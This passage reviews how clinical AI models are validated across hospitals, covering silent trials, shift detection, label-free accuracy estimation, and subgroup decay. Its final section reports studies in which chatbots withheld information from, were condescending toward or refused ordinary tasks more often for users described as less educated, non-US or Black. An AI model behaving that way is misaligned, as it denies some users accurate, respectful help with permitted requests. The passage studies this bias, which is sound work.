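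In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues took five trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia, with 1,513 patients in total, and built a model on each to predict who would be in remission after four weeks. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which chance is 0.5. It averaged 0.72 on the patients used to build the model, 0.60 in cross-validation within the same trial, and 0.54 on patients from the other trials. Only 3 of the 20 pairings of a training trial with a different test trial beat chance. Building a model on four trials and testing it on the fifth also gave 0.54.

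The trials were more alike than ordinary hospitals are. Large companies ran all of them, using the same symptom scale and keeping similar records. Chekroud and colleagues offer three explanations for the failure. The patients may have differed too much between trials, since one trial enrolled teenagers and another enrolled older adults. The data may have lacked what predicts recovery, such as patients' social circumstances. Or the outcome may depend on details of how each trial recruited and treated people. A model built on a single trial cannot learn the effect of these details because they are the same for everyone in it.

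*Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* (Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more mundane explanation, that the models had too many inputs. Chekroud and colleagues had used 217 inputs with at most about 1,400 patients, which makes it easy to fit noise. To test this explanation, Hieronymus and colleagues drew their training and test patients from the same mixture of trials, so that a change of trial could not cause a failure. The same type of model scored 0.58 with 33 inputs. When they added 184 columns of random numbers, the score fell to 0.54, the figure Chekroud and colleagues had found.

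They then combined five kinds of model, limited them to the 33 inputs and trained them on 4,384 patients. Balanced accuracy was 63% on other patients from the same 18 trials and 68% on patients from three held-out trials. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* reports a similar success. Models trained on patients with established schizophrenia predicted remission in patients with a first episode of psychosis, and vice versa, with a balanced accuracy of 64% to 66%.

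So the claim that schizophrenia models cannot carry over to new trials looks too strong. But the original models still failed, even though several had looked better than chance in cross-validation within one trial. An external test can show that such a model fails, but not whether the new setting caused the failure or the model had never learned much. A balanced accuracy of 0.68 is also modest, since a model with that sensitivity and specificity is wrong about nearly a third of patients wherever it is used.

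Reviews that list internal and external scores for the same model show how much performance can change on outside data. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, found 47 studies that had built such models for intensive care, only 14 of which included an external validation. One model's AUROC barely changed, from 0.902 internally to 0.889 externally, while another's fell from 0.787 to 0.656. A third scored 0.799 internally, 0.763 on one outside dataset and 0.676 on another. If its developers had tested it only on the first outside dataset, they could have reported that it carried over well.

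Comparisons between different models are weaker evidence. *Machine learning-based prediction models for noninvasive respiratory support failure* (Akgün, Al-Otaibi and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 studies of models that predict which patients will need a ventilator. The average AUROC was 0.86 in internal tests and 0.81 in external ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.39).

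*Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) is the broadest comparison of AI with clinicians. It covers 171 studies, with 209,772 patients, of models that regulators had approved or hospitals were using. For patients from the country or city where the model was built, AI was right 82.9% of the time and clinicians 77.3%, a statistically significant difference (*p* < 0.001). For patients from elsewhere, AI was right 74.1% of the time and clinicians 76.3%, which is not a significant difference (*p* = 0.45).

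The two sets of figures come from different studies of different models, and often of different diseases, so the nine-point difference doesn't measure how much accuracy a model loses when it is moved. Accuracy also depends on how common the disease is. Clinicians scored nearly the same in both sets, which weakly suggests that the cases were about equally hard, but the paired results for kidney injury are better evidence of what happens to a given model.

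Chen and colleagues also overstate the evidence when they describe AI as performing on a par with clinicians in unfamiliar places. The *p*-value implies that the true gap there could be anything from about 8 points in the clinicians' favour to 3 or 4 in the AI's. In lower-middle-income countries AI was 5.5 points behind, but that difference was not significant either, because there were so few studies. Only 4.9% of the patient groups came from such countries and none came from low-income ones, so a hospital in Malawi could learn almost nothing about its own patients from these results. The review also omits newer systems, because its literature search ended in January 2024, more than two years before publication.

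### Whether a model can ever be "validated"

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* supports its argument with examples of how much patients and measurements vary. Patient populations differ widely even among hospitals of the same type that use the same inclusion criteria. In the ovarian tumour study, the average patient age at the nine largest centres ranged from 43 to 56.

Differences in how hospitals measure and record data are a less obvious problem. One network for detecting hip fractures on X-rays had an AUROC of 0.78. This fell to 0.67 when researchers compared only patients of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, and to 0.52, barely better than chance, when they also matched the scanner and how urgently the doctor had ordered the scan. The network had apparently been using signs of how the hospital handled each patient. In another study, the share of women recorded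 as taking hormones ranged from about 0 to 20% depending on who examined them, partly because some clinicians asked more thoroughly. More careful measurement at a new hospital can even make a model less accurate, because the model learned how less careful measurements relate to the outcome.

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues conclude that a single external validation shows only how a model performs in one place at one time. They reject the habit of calling a model validated once its AUROC passes 0.7 or 0.8. They also question journals that require every paper on a new model to include an external validation, because developers can pick a setting where the result is good. They argue that even success at dozens of varied sites would not guarantee success at the next one.

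That last point is true of any evidence about the future. A hospital needs to know how likely the model is to fall short, not to have a guarantee, and it can estimate this from results at many sites. Testing the model of deaths on 24 groups of covid-19 patients did not validate it, but showed that it would probably rank patients tolerably well at a new hospital and that its probabilities might be far off. A hospital could reasonably decide from this to recalibrate the model before using it or to choose another. The paper recommends that developers test at many sites and report how much performance varies, and that each hospital run a local validation before use and keep monitoring afterwards.

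### Testing at every hospital, repeatedly

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *All models are local*, want to replace external validation altogether. They point out that researchers often choose outside datasets because the data are available, while companies sell one model across many countries. Many models also use "operational inputs", such as orders for blood tests, which reflect how a hospital works as well as how ill the patient is. Youssef and colleagues argue that we should not expect such a model to work everywhere. They would want to know how a model that predicts which patients will be readmitted could do equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

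They instead propose recurring local validation, which they borrow from how software companies maintain machine-learning systems. A hospital first tests the model on its own past records. It then runs the model silently on current patients, tunes it on the resulting data, and repeats the tests at intervals for as long as it uses the model. Epic's move from one fixed sepsis model to local tuning is the kind of change they have in mind.

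Small hospitals have few patients, which makes validation difficult. A rule of thumb in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* is to include at least 100 to 200 people with the outcome. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested version 2 of the Epic model at nine hospitals in the Boston-based Mass General Brigham group. Two were very small "critical access" hospitals, which together had 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months. At that rate, one such hospital would need about 11 months to collect 100 cases and nearly two years to collect 200. Under a stricter definition of sepsis, the two had only 19 cases, so one of them would need almost five years to reach 100. By then the earliest cases would be too old to reflect current care well.

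Breaking the results down by subgroup would take far longer. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, a shorter version of their argument, Youssef and colleagues say that local validation can robustly assess fairness. That may hold for a large university hospital, but a hospital with 50 cases of sepsis has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points on the model's overall sensitivity, before anyone divides the cases by age or race.

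Youssef and colleagues recommend a pilot phase even for hospitals without data. They argue against relying instead on a model validated on a similar population, because nobody has a validated measure of how similar two populations are, and two hospitals with similar patients may have different equipment and routines. They note that researchers adapted a general model of patient deterioration to covid-19 with small amounts of data from the first weeks of the pandemic. But a hospital needs more patients to establish that an adjusted model is good enough than to adjust it, and it should not use the same patients for both.

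Small hospitals that run the same model could share the work by pooling their results, and the shrinkage methods used for small subgroups apply equally well to small hospitals. Each hospital would then rely partly on patients from elsewhere, which brings back much of what external validation offers. An external test can also spare hospitals duplicated effort. One team at Michigan established that version 1 had a serious problem, and hundreds of hospitals could have acted on that finding without repeating the test. Many would not have tested the model themselves, since Wong and colleagues say that health systems commonly install such tools without validating them.

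The proposal's recurring validation is also difficult because a model in use changes the outcomes that evaluators later score it on. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 30% risk of a complication, and doctors respond with a treatment that halves that risk. Only 15 patients have the complication, so in the next validation the model appears to overestimate risk by a factor of two. If the hospital retrained the model on these records, it would give similar patients a lower risk, and doctors might withhold the treatment that had protected the earlier patients.

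Testing a sepsis model after it goes live can overstate its accuracy. Wong and colleagues counted patients as having a suspected infection only if clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, which makes the alert more likely to count as correct. Version 2 was already live when they tested it, so this could have raised its scores. They think the effect was probably small, because the share of patients with sepsis did not change and version 1 had already been sending alerts at all four sites.

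External tests are best done first, followed by local ones. A buyer can use results from many other hospitals to judge whether a model is worth a trial and how much its performance is likely to vary. Local results should count for more when stating where the model's competence ends at one hospital, provided there are enough of them. If there are too few, that limit should be recorded as "not established", however well the model performed elsewhere.

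### Silent trials

A silent trial avoids the feedback problem because staff don't see the model's scores and so can't react to them. The hospital connects a fixed version of the model to its live records, stores every prediction and waits for the outcomes. This is also a more realistic test than running the model on old records, because the model has only the information in the system at the time of each prediction. An old record may list a diagnosis or laboratory result under the day of admission even though staff entered it later, so a model tested on that record gets information it would not have had in time.

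Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 this way before the hospital group decided whether to use it. They trained the model on about 250,000 local encounters from early 2023. From March to August 2024, it scored every adult patient every 15 minutes, and the record system stored the scores without showing them to clinicians. The test covered 198,494 encounters.

Measured against three official definitions of sepsis, the stored scores had an AUROC of 0.89 under the definition most common in research, 0.94 under one that the US government uses to judge hospital quality, and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. The patients and scores were the same each time, so changing the definition alone moved the AUROC by 0.09, almost as much as the gap of 0.10 between the best and worst of the four health systems in the other test of version 2. A sepsis model's reported performance is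 therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

The breakdown by type of visit is more sobering. Under the research definition:

| Type of visit | Encounters | Sepsis cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department, then home | 135,163 | 374 | 0.92 |
| Emergency department, then admitted | 43,247 | 4,328 | 0.75 |
| Admitted directly | 8,983 | 919 | 0.80 |
| Admitted after an operation | 9,704 | 210 | 0.84 |
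| All, including maternity | 198,494 | 5,832 | 0.89 |

Two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home, very few of whom had sepsis. Ranking them below patients with sepsis is easy, and it raises the overall AUROC. Three quarters of the sepsis cases were among people admitted through the emergency department, and for that group the AUROC was only 0.75. A ward doctor deciding which admitted patients to worry about would get much less help than the overall AUROC of 0.89 implies. By comparison, the differences between the recorded racial groups were small, with AUROCs from 0.88 to 0.92.

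A silent trial also lets a hospital estimate the workload before staff take it on. At a threshold of 9 out of 100, the model would have caught 82% of sepsis cases, with a median warning of 3.4 hours. It would have flagged about 42,000 encounters over the 168 days, or 250 a day across the nine hospitals, of which about 29 would have involved sepsis. The hospital group can decide whether it has enough nurses to check 250 patients a day, or use the stored scores to calculate how many more cases a higher threshold would miss.

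Evaluations on live patients are rare, whether silent or not. Of the 47 kidney injury studies that Shi and colleagues reviewed, 45 used only past records. Silent trials are harder to run when a hospital already depends on an older model. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions of the Epic model silently side by side, but the four health systems needed alerts for patient care. They ran version 1 in the background while version 2 sent the alerts, which made the comparison possible but meant that version 2 could influence the outcomes. Silent trials also keep patients from benefiting from a good model while its output is hidden.

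A silent trial cannot establish that the model improves care, because nobody acts on the output. Doctors may ignore a correct alert or trust a wrong one, and they may already have suspected sepsis. When Dutta and colleagues counted only the predictions made before anyone had ordered a lactate test, a common first step when doctors suspect sepsis, the AUROC under the research definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75. A timely warning is useful only if earlier treatment helps the patient who receives it. To test whether the model improves care, a hospital has to switch it on for some patients or wards and compare their outcomes with those of the rest.

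The labels also limit a silent trial. The research definition counts patients as septic only if clinicians eventually gave them antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis everybody missed is recorded as not having sepsis. If the model flagged that patient, the trial would record a false alarm. Catching such patients is the main reason to buy a sepsis model, and to count them as correct detections, doctors would have to review the records of patients who were flagged but never treated.

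## Detecting that a new population differs, with few or no labels

A hospital that runs a silent trial may wait months for outcomes, which machine-learning researchers call labels, but it has its patients' ages, test results and scans on the first day. Researchers have developed many ways to compare a new site with an old one without labels. Some only detect that the patients differ. Others estimate how accurate the model will be, which requires much stronger assumptions.

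### Testing whether the inputs differ

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. For a single number such as age, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of patients below each age at the two sites and takes the largest gap. A scan has too many pixels for this, so researchers first compress it to a few numbers.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of compressing images to detect shifts between two sets, using small pictures of digits and everyday objects altered by rotation, noise or other changes. The best method ran the existing classifier on both sets and compared the probabilities it gave to each class, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of classes. It detected 47% of the shifts from 100 new images and 79% from 10,000. When only a tenth of the images had changed, it detected 25%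 of the shifts from 100 images, so a small sample can easily miss a new minority of patients.

They also tried a domain classifier, a second model trained to tell which site each case came from. If it beats chance on cases held back from training, the sites differ. With 200 held-back patients, half from each site, random guessing would get about 100 right and exceed 114 only about 2% of the time. This method needed more data, detecting 21% of the shifts from 100 images. But it also ranks the new cases by how unfamiliar they look, so a doctor can check the top of the list to see what has changed.

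A statistically significant difference may be too small to matter. Suppose patients at the new hospital are six months older on average, and ages at both hospitals have a standard deviation of 15 years. With 100 patients from each hospital, a test would almost certainly miss the difference. With 20,000 from each, the *p*-value would typically be about 0.001, although a six-month age difference would hardly affect any model. Rabanser and colleagues even found a shift between the standard training and test images of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. They checked whether this shift was harmful and found no cause for concern.

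That check uses some labels. An expert labels the new cases that the domain classifier rates as least like the original population, and the evaluator scores the model on them. A good score is reassuring, but a bad one is harder to interpret, because these cases were chosen for being unusual and the model may do better on the rest.

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, recommend distinguishing the hypothesis that the data have not changed from the hypothesis that performance has fallen by no more than a tolerance fixed in advance. A hospital mostly cares about the second, and testing it directly requires outcomes.

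### A large shift that did no harm

In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) show how much the two hypotheses can differ. They tested how well PathGen-CLIP, a model trained on pathology images and text, recognises tumours in microscope images of tissue. Three hospitals with the same make of scanner served as the reference, and two new hospitals used different makes, Hamamatsu and Philips.

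Every measure of input shift was far above the normal variation within the reference hospitals. The Mahalanobis distance was about 130 times its normal level at the Hamamatsu hospital and 270 times at the Philips hospital. Yet the model's AUROC fell by about 0.25 at the Hamamatsu hospital and rose slightly at the Philips hospital, so anyone using that distance to choose between the two would have wrongly rejected the Philips hospital.

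Guan and Zhou also propose monitoring the model's confidence. Their index is twice the average distance between the predicted probability and 50%, so it is 0 if every prediction is 50% and 1 if every prediction is either 0% or 100%. The index fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the Hamamatsu hospital, where AUROC also fell, and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at the Philips hospital, where AUROC also rose.

Guan and Zhou describe this as a close relationship, but the evidence is weak. They drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each hospital. That is 100,000 images per hospital, and one hospital supplied only 34,904, so the batches overlap heavily. Images from one hospital also share a scanner and a staining method. This leaves two independent comparisons, and an index that moved up or down at random would match both a quarter of the time. Guan and Zhou also designed the index after plotting the model's predictions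 at these same hospitals.

### Why inputs alone cannot settle it

Even a much better index would miss some differences in accuracy, however much unlabelled data it used. For example, two hospitals, A and B, could have patients with identical records. At both, the model predicts a complication for half the patients and no complication for the other half. At hospital A, 90% of both kinds of prediction are right. Doctors at hospital B give high-risk patients a preventive treatment that the records don't mention, so only 40% of the patients with a predicted complication go on to have one. The other predictions at hospital B are still right 90% of the time, so the model's accuracy is 90% at hospital A and 65% at hospital B.

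The inputs are the same at both hospitals, so the model's predictions and confidence are the same. Any method that uses only these must return the same estimate for both. An estimate of 90% is wrong by 25 points at hospital B, and the midpoint, 77.5%, is wrong by 12.5 points at both hospitals.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that estimating a classifier's accuracy at a new site is in general as hard as finding the best possible predictor for that site. Even if an evaluator knows everything about the old site and the exact distribution of inputs at the new one, they can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy at the new site only if some assumption about the shift also determines *p*(*y* | *x*) there, the chance of each outcome for each kind of patient. Anyone who knew *p*(*y* | *x*) could build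 the best possible predictor.

Two reasonable assumptions about how a population has changed can lead to different estimates of a test's performance. Take a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% at an old site where 20% of patients have the disease. It flags 24% of patients there, and 67% of those are ill (the positive predictive value). At a new site it flags 38%. If the disease is more common but looks the same (label shift), 40% of the new patients must have it, and the positive predictive value rises to 84%. If patients with the same test result face the same risk as before (covariate shift), the positive predictive value is still 67%. Both assumptions are consistent with the flagged share of 38%, so that share can't be used to choose between them.

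Checking a few outcomes can show whether a model is less accurate in a new population, even when a million unlabelled records cannot. If the new hospital checked 50 randomly chosen patients, the model would be right about at least 40 of them 99% of the time at hospital A and less than 2% of the time at hospital B. The sample has to be random, and if the model predicts five-year survival, the hospital would have to wait five years for the outcomes.

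### Estimating accuracy anyway

Importance weighting, which assumes covariate shift, reweights the old site's results to match the new site's mix of patients. If the over-80s go from a tenth of patients to half, each of them gets a weight of 5 and everyone else gets a weight of 0.56. With many inputs, a domain classifier can supply the weights. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of patients from each site and gives a patient a 75% chance of coming from the new site, that patient's weight is 75/25, or 3.

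Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. In the over-80s example, weighting 1,000 patients from the old population gives an estimate about as precise as 360 equally weighted patients would.

The old site's outcomes may also be incomplete. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) describes a model built at one hospital and tested at three others, where researchers could see an outcome only if a clinician had ordered the relevant laboratory test. Clinicians order tests more readily for some patients than others, so the patients with known outcomes are not typical. The paper finds that correcting for covariate shift alone can misrepresent performance. Its own method, which also corrects for the selective testing, had the least bias across the three hospitals.

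Methods that use a confidence threshold don't need weights. Garg and colleagues call their version average thresholded confidence (ATC). Suppose a model was right about 900 of 1,000 patients at the old site. The evaluator finds the level that the model's confidence exceeded for exactly 900 of those patients, say 62%, then counts the patients at the new site for whom it exceeds that level. If there are 780 out of 1,000, the estimated accuracy is 78%. On a range of image and text benchmarks, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

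ATC assumes that the share of low-confidence cases keeps matching the share of errors. This is plausible when a blurry scanner makes the model both less confident and less accurate. The assumption fails when the model is confidently wrong about new patients, and ATC would give hospitals A and B the same score.

### How good the estimates are

The largest recent test is in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a tool called MOVAL. MOVAL sets a separate threshold or correction for each class, because models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. It averages several performance estimates made this way. The paper compares MOVAL's estimates with the true results under 197 shifts in image classification. Of these, 190 were artificial corruptions of everyday pictures,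 and seven were collections of skin lesion images from other institutions.

ATC's estimates of accuracy were off by 4.4 percentage points on average, and separate thresholds for each class reduced this to 3.5. The full tool was off by 3.1 points. But the measures that doctors need were much harder to estimate:

| Measure | MOVAL's average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3.1 |
| AUROC | 8.1 |
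| Sensitivity | 15.8 |
| Positive predictive value | 24.1 |

Some of these errors are large because the averages give rare classes as much weight as common ones, and one of the three tasks had 100 classes. But even on the task with 10 classes, estimates of sensitivity were typically off by 9.5 points, so they would be of little use to a hospital that requires a sensitivity of 90%. The researchers also used different combinations of methods for different tasks and measures, and a hospital without labels may not know which combination to pick.

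MOVAL is meant for changes in how images are taken, such as a new scanner. Li and colleagues say it works best when the patients come from similar regions and demographic groups, with similar patterns of disease, and doctors label cases in the same way. A hospital asking whether a model will work for a different population does not meet these conditions. For more severe shifts, Li and colleagues recommend checking MOVAL's estimates on a small labelled sample.

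Other researchers try only to detect harmful shifts, without estimating accuracy. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, which generates many variants of a model that all fit its training data about equally well. The variants mostly agree on familiar patients, because the training data determine the answer. D3M raises an alarm if they disagree unusually often about a new batch. In tests that included hospital records, Nguyen and colleagues report few false alarms on harmless shifts and detection rates competitive with those of other methods on harmful ones.

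*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to models such as TabPFN, which predict new patients' outcomes from a table of patients with known outcomes, without further training. Its detector, CALD, briefly retrains the last part of the model to change its answers for the new batch while still predicting correctly for a set of old, labelled patients. The model can do both if the new patients are different enough, but if they resemble the old ones, its predictions for the old patients get worse. Across 14 datasets, CALD matched or beat 15 other detectors on harmful shifts and was less prone to false alarms on harmless ones.

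The guarantees are weaker than the results. CALD's false-alarm rate has a proven limit of about 6% with a 5% threshold and 99 calibration runs, but that limit applies to batches in which nothing has changed, not to harmless shifts. It also doesn't cover the main comparison, in which the researchers chose one setting for each dataset using data they knew had shifted. A hospital wouldn't have such data. A second theorem guarantees that the signal appears when the shift is severe enough, but its condition did not hold on any of the ten datasets where they checked it. Both alarms would also behave the same way at hospitals A and B, where the inputs are identical.

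### Simulating the shift beforehand

A developer who expects a particular change can simulate it by altering existing labelled data. Dimming a photograph of a mole does not affect the diagnosis, so the original label still holds and the evaluator can measure accuracy directly. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) automates this with ModelAuditor, which is built on the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The user answers questions about where the model will be used, and two copies of the language model then debate which measures to use and which of 22 kinds of alteration to apply, such as changes in brightness, image compression or tissue staining. An audit takes less than ten minutes and costs under 50 cents.

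ModelAuditor was tested on a melanoma classifier that had done very well in a 2020 competition, and was told that rural clinics would use the classifier with smartphone cameras. Modest changes in brightness cut the classifier's sensitivity from 59% to 47%. It also did worse when the mole was not centred and slightly enlarged. ModelAuditor's plain-language summary included a warning that the classifier would miss one in three melanomas under typical clinic lighting. This understates the problem, because a classifier with 47% sensitivity misses more than half of melanomas, so a clinic should read the numbers as well as the summary.

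The classifier's AUROC fell by more than 15% on a separate set of photographs with uneven lighting, off-centre moles and cluttered backgrounds. This is consistent with the audit, but the photographs differed from the training images in several ways at once, so the fall does not confirm any one of the predicted causes.

The researchers also retrained models on images altered in the ways ModelAuditor had suggested. They report that this recovered 15 to 25% of the performance lost on data from other hospitals. It did better than a standard set of alterations, which made skin lesion models trained in Vienna worse on Australian patients.

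Kuhn and Buettner acknowledge that no catalogue of simulated shifts can be complete. The method is also best suited to changes in the image itself. Adjusting brightness or contrast cannot simulate a shift from Viennese patients to Australian patients with different diseases, or reproduce the undisclosed treatment at hospital B.

### Separating the causes once outcomes arrive

When outcomes are available from both sites, an evaluator can work out how much of a fall in accuracy comes from each kind of shift. Suppose a model serves two groups:

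| | Share at old site | Share at new site | Error at old site | Error at new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Group 2 | 20% | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 8% | 17.5% |

The overall error rises by 9.5 points. With the new mix of patients but the old error rates, it would have been 12.5%, so covariate shift accounts for 4.5 points. The rise from 12.5% to 17.5% is outcome shift, which accounts for the other 5. In symbols, if *Z*₀(*x*) and *Z*₁(*x*) are the average losses for patients of type *x* at the old and new sites, and *E*₀ and *E*₁ are averages over each site's patients, then

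rise in loss = (*E*₁[*Z*₀] − *E*₀[*Z*₀]) + *E*₁[*Z*₁ − *Z*₀]

The split depends on which change is made first. Changing the error rates first, while keeping the old mix, would raise the error from 8% to 10%, and changing the mix would then add 7.5 points. Outcome shift would account for 2 points of the increase instead of 5, so evaluators have to state which order they used.

The averages also hide who is affected. The 5 points of outcome shift are 10 points for group 2 and none for group 1. In *"Who experiences large model decay and why?"*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) introduce SHIFT, a set of statistical tests that looks for such groups. The user first chooses a minimum group size, *ε*, and a tolerance, *τ*. SHIFT then tests two null hypotheses:

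- In every subgroup that makes up more than *ε* of the patients at both sites, covariate shift has raised the loss by no more than *τ*.
- In every such subgroup, outcome shift has raised the loss by no more than *τ*.

Rejecting either hypothesis means that at least one sizeable group has lost too much accuracy for that reason. With a minimum size of 10% and a tolerance of 5 points, the outcome hypothesis in the example is false because of group 2. The covariate hypothesis is true, since the change of mix adds 4.5 points overall and nothing within either group. With a minimum size of 25%, group 2 would not count, because it was only 20% of patients at the old site. The largest remaining loss from outcome shift would be the 5 points for everyone, which is within the tolerance, so the hospital would get no warning about group 2. The choice of *ε* and *τ* therefore largely determines what the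 tests can find.

SHIFT uses separate data to find a subgroup and to test it. It models the loss at each site on one part of the data, picks out the patients whose predicted loss has risen by more than *τ*, and tests that group on the rest. If it rejects a hypothesis, a second stage looks for the variables responsible. For each candidate, such as age or employment, the null hypothesis is that a shift in that variable explains the losses to within *τ* in every large enough subgroup. SHIFT flags the candidates it *fails* to reject. If the true explanation is among the candidates, SHIFT flags it about 95% of the time in large samples, but with little data it also flags many wrong ones.

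In simulations with 8,000 records from each site, SHIFT detected a harmful covariate shift in a subgroup 94% of the time and a harmful outcome shift 56% of the time. The better of two standard tests detected them 46% and 26% of the time. Because SHIFT missed 44% of the harmful outcome shifts even with thousands of outcomes from each site, a negative result at a small hospital does not rule one out.

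Singh and colleagues also tried SHIFT on a model trained on Nebraska census data to predict who has public health insurance. The model's accuracy was 13.7 points lower in Louisiana. SHIFT found both kinds of shift, with outcome shift affecting a group of about half the Louisianans, for whom accuracy fell by 19.4 points. Demographic variables could explain both shifts. Using those variables to update the model only for the affected group raised its overall AUROC from 0.69 to 0.75, compared with 0.73 when the model was retrained for everyone. The intervals for the two updates overlap, so the targeted one may not be better. Singh and colleagues also report a subgroup in which full retraining did much worse than the targeted update, but they chose that subgroup because full retraining had done badly there.

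The other case was a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly. Its accuracy fell by 6.1 points when it moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which treats many patients who cannot afford care elsewhere. It fell by 15.4 points for one group that made up about 42% of the new patients. SHIFT's leading explanation for both covariate and outcome shift was the number of emergency department visits. The researchers then checked how each hospital had extracted its data and found that the two had computed this number differently. After they corrected it, the accuracy loss from covariate shift was no longer significant.

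## Experiments that vary who uses a general-purpose model

Unlike a hospital risk score, which receives the same fields for every patient, a chatbot receives whatever its user types. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes two volunteers who asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, about the same scenario, a stroke that bleeds into the space around the brain. One wrote of having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever" and was correctly advised to seek immediate medical attention. The other wrote of a "terrible headache" and was told that it might be a migraine and to rest in a dark, quiet room, advice that could kill a real patient.

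If some groups tend to write clearer messages than others, a model can serve them unequally without any information about who they are. Suppose it correctly answers 95% of clearly worded questions and 60% of vague ones. A group that words 90% of its questions clearly will get right answers to 91.5% of them, and a group that words half of them clearly will get right answers to 77.5%. A benchmark of only clear questions would show 95% accuracy for both groups.

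An evaluator can isolate the effect of a stated identity by keeping the question fixed and adding a sentence about who is asking. Rewriting the question as different people might phrase it shows how accuracy changes with the wording. The evaluator has to recruit real users to learn how often people use each wording, what they leave out, and what they do with the answer.

### Stating who is asking

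In 2024 Poole-Dayan and colleagues gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, each preceded by a short biography of the user. The biographies varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin. According to the summary in *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), all three models were significantly less accurate for users who had less education, had weaker English or came from outside the United States. The models also withheld information from these users more often and were more likely to be condescending. All three models are long out of date, so the study shows that such an effect can occur but is weak evidence about current models.

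*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on a later model, Llama 3.3 70B, with 18 identities covering education, religion, race, career, age and gender. Accuracy on the misconception questions differed by up to 3.8 percentage points between identities. They also trained a simple classifier to tell true answers from false ones using the model's internal activations, and its accuracy stayed at 86 to 87% for every identity. They conclude that the model has the same knowledge available for every user, and that the stated identity affects which answer it gives.

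The 3.8-point gap is between the best and worst of 18 identities, so chance probably widened it. On average, an identity's score was 0.9 points from the mean. On a harder test of general knowledge, the average distance was 0.35 points for Llama 3.3 but 4.5 points for gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. One model's result is therefore a poor guide to another's. Instructing gpt-oss to disregard the user's identity reduced its average distance from 4.5 points to 0.6. Across the three models in the study, however, the same instruction made refusals of harmful requests vary more between identities. Deleting irrelevant identity details before the model received the question worked better, reducing the variation by 77% on average.

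People seldom introduce themselves before asking a question, so Haq and Saldías compared how models respond to stated identities and to dialect. They gave two small open-weight models the openings of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion or politics and asked for a one-sentence response. Some prompts began with a biography describing the user as a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. The others had no biography, and their instruction was in African American English, Singaporean English or standard American English.

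One of the models, Qwen3-VL 8B, never refused. The other, Gemma 3 12B, often failed to do the task, usually by replying with something like a request for the full prompt. Haq and Saldías call these replies soft refusals:

| Prompt | Soft refusals, out of about 2,200 |
|---|---|
| Biography of a Black man | 630 |
| Biography of a White or Singaporean man (average of the two) | 424 |
| No biography, standard American English | 95 |
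| No biography, African American English | 116 |
| No biography, Singaporean English | 16 |

After adjusting for prompt difficulty, the researchers found that describing the user as Black instead of White raised the refusal rate by 7.5 points. They attribute the pattern to safety filters that react to explicit words about identity, which prompts written in dialect don't contain.

The counts fit that explanation poorly. Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 failures were outright refusals on policy grounds, and the White biography produced more of those than any other prompt. Most of the increase in soft refusals also appeared with any biography. The biographies added a job title and the words "I need help with this" to an unfinished sentence, and the model may have failed to treat the fragment as the whole task. That would not explain the extra failures for the Black biography, since the biographies differed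 by only one word.

The other effects were small. Responses to the Black and Singaporean biographies scored about 0.01 lower than responses to the White one on similarity to the original Wikipedia text, where 1 is a perfect match. This measure doesn't test whether a response is true.

The dialect prompts are also artificial. Haq and Saldías used a single sentence for each dialect, with the African American one beginning "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", and kept the rest of the prompt in standard English. Testing one sentence on more than 2,000 topics measures that sentence's effect precisely, but does not show the effect of the many others a speaker might write. Haq and Saldías warn against reading their results as evidence about natural dialect.

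### Rewriting the question

Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, rewrote whole questions. They used a program that applies the documented grammar rules of different varieties of English. For African American English, for example, it turns "She is always studying" into "She always be studying". They tested three models on six varieties and left the answer options unchanged. Singaporean English generally caused the largest losses:

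| Accuracy in standard American, then Singaporean English | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
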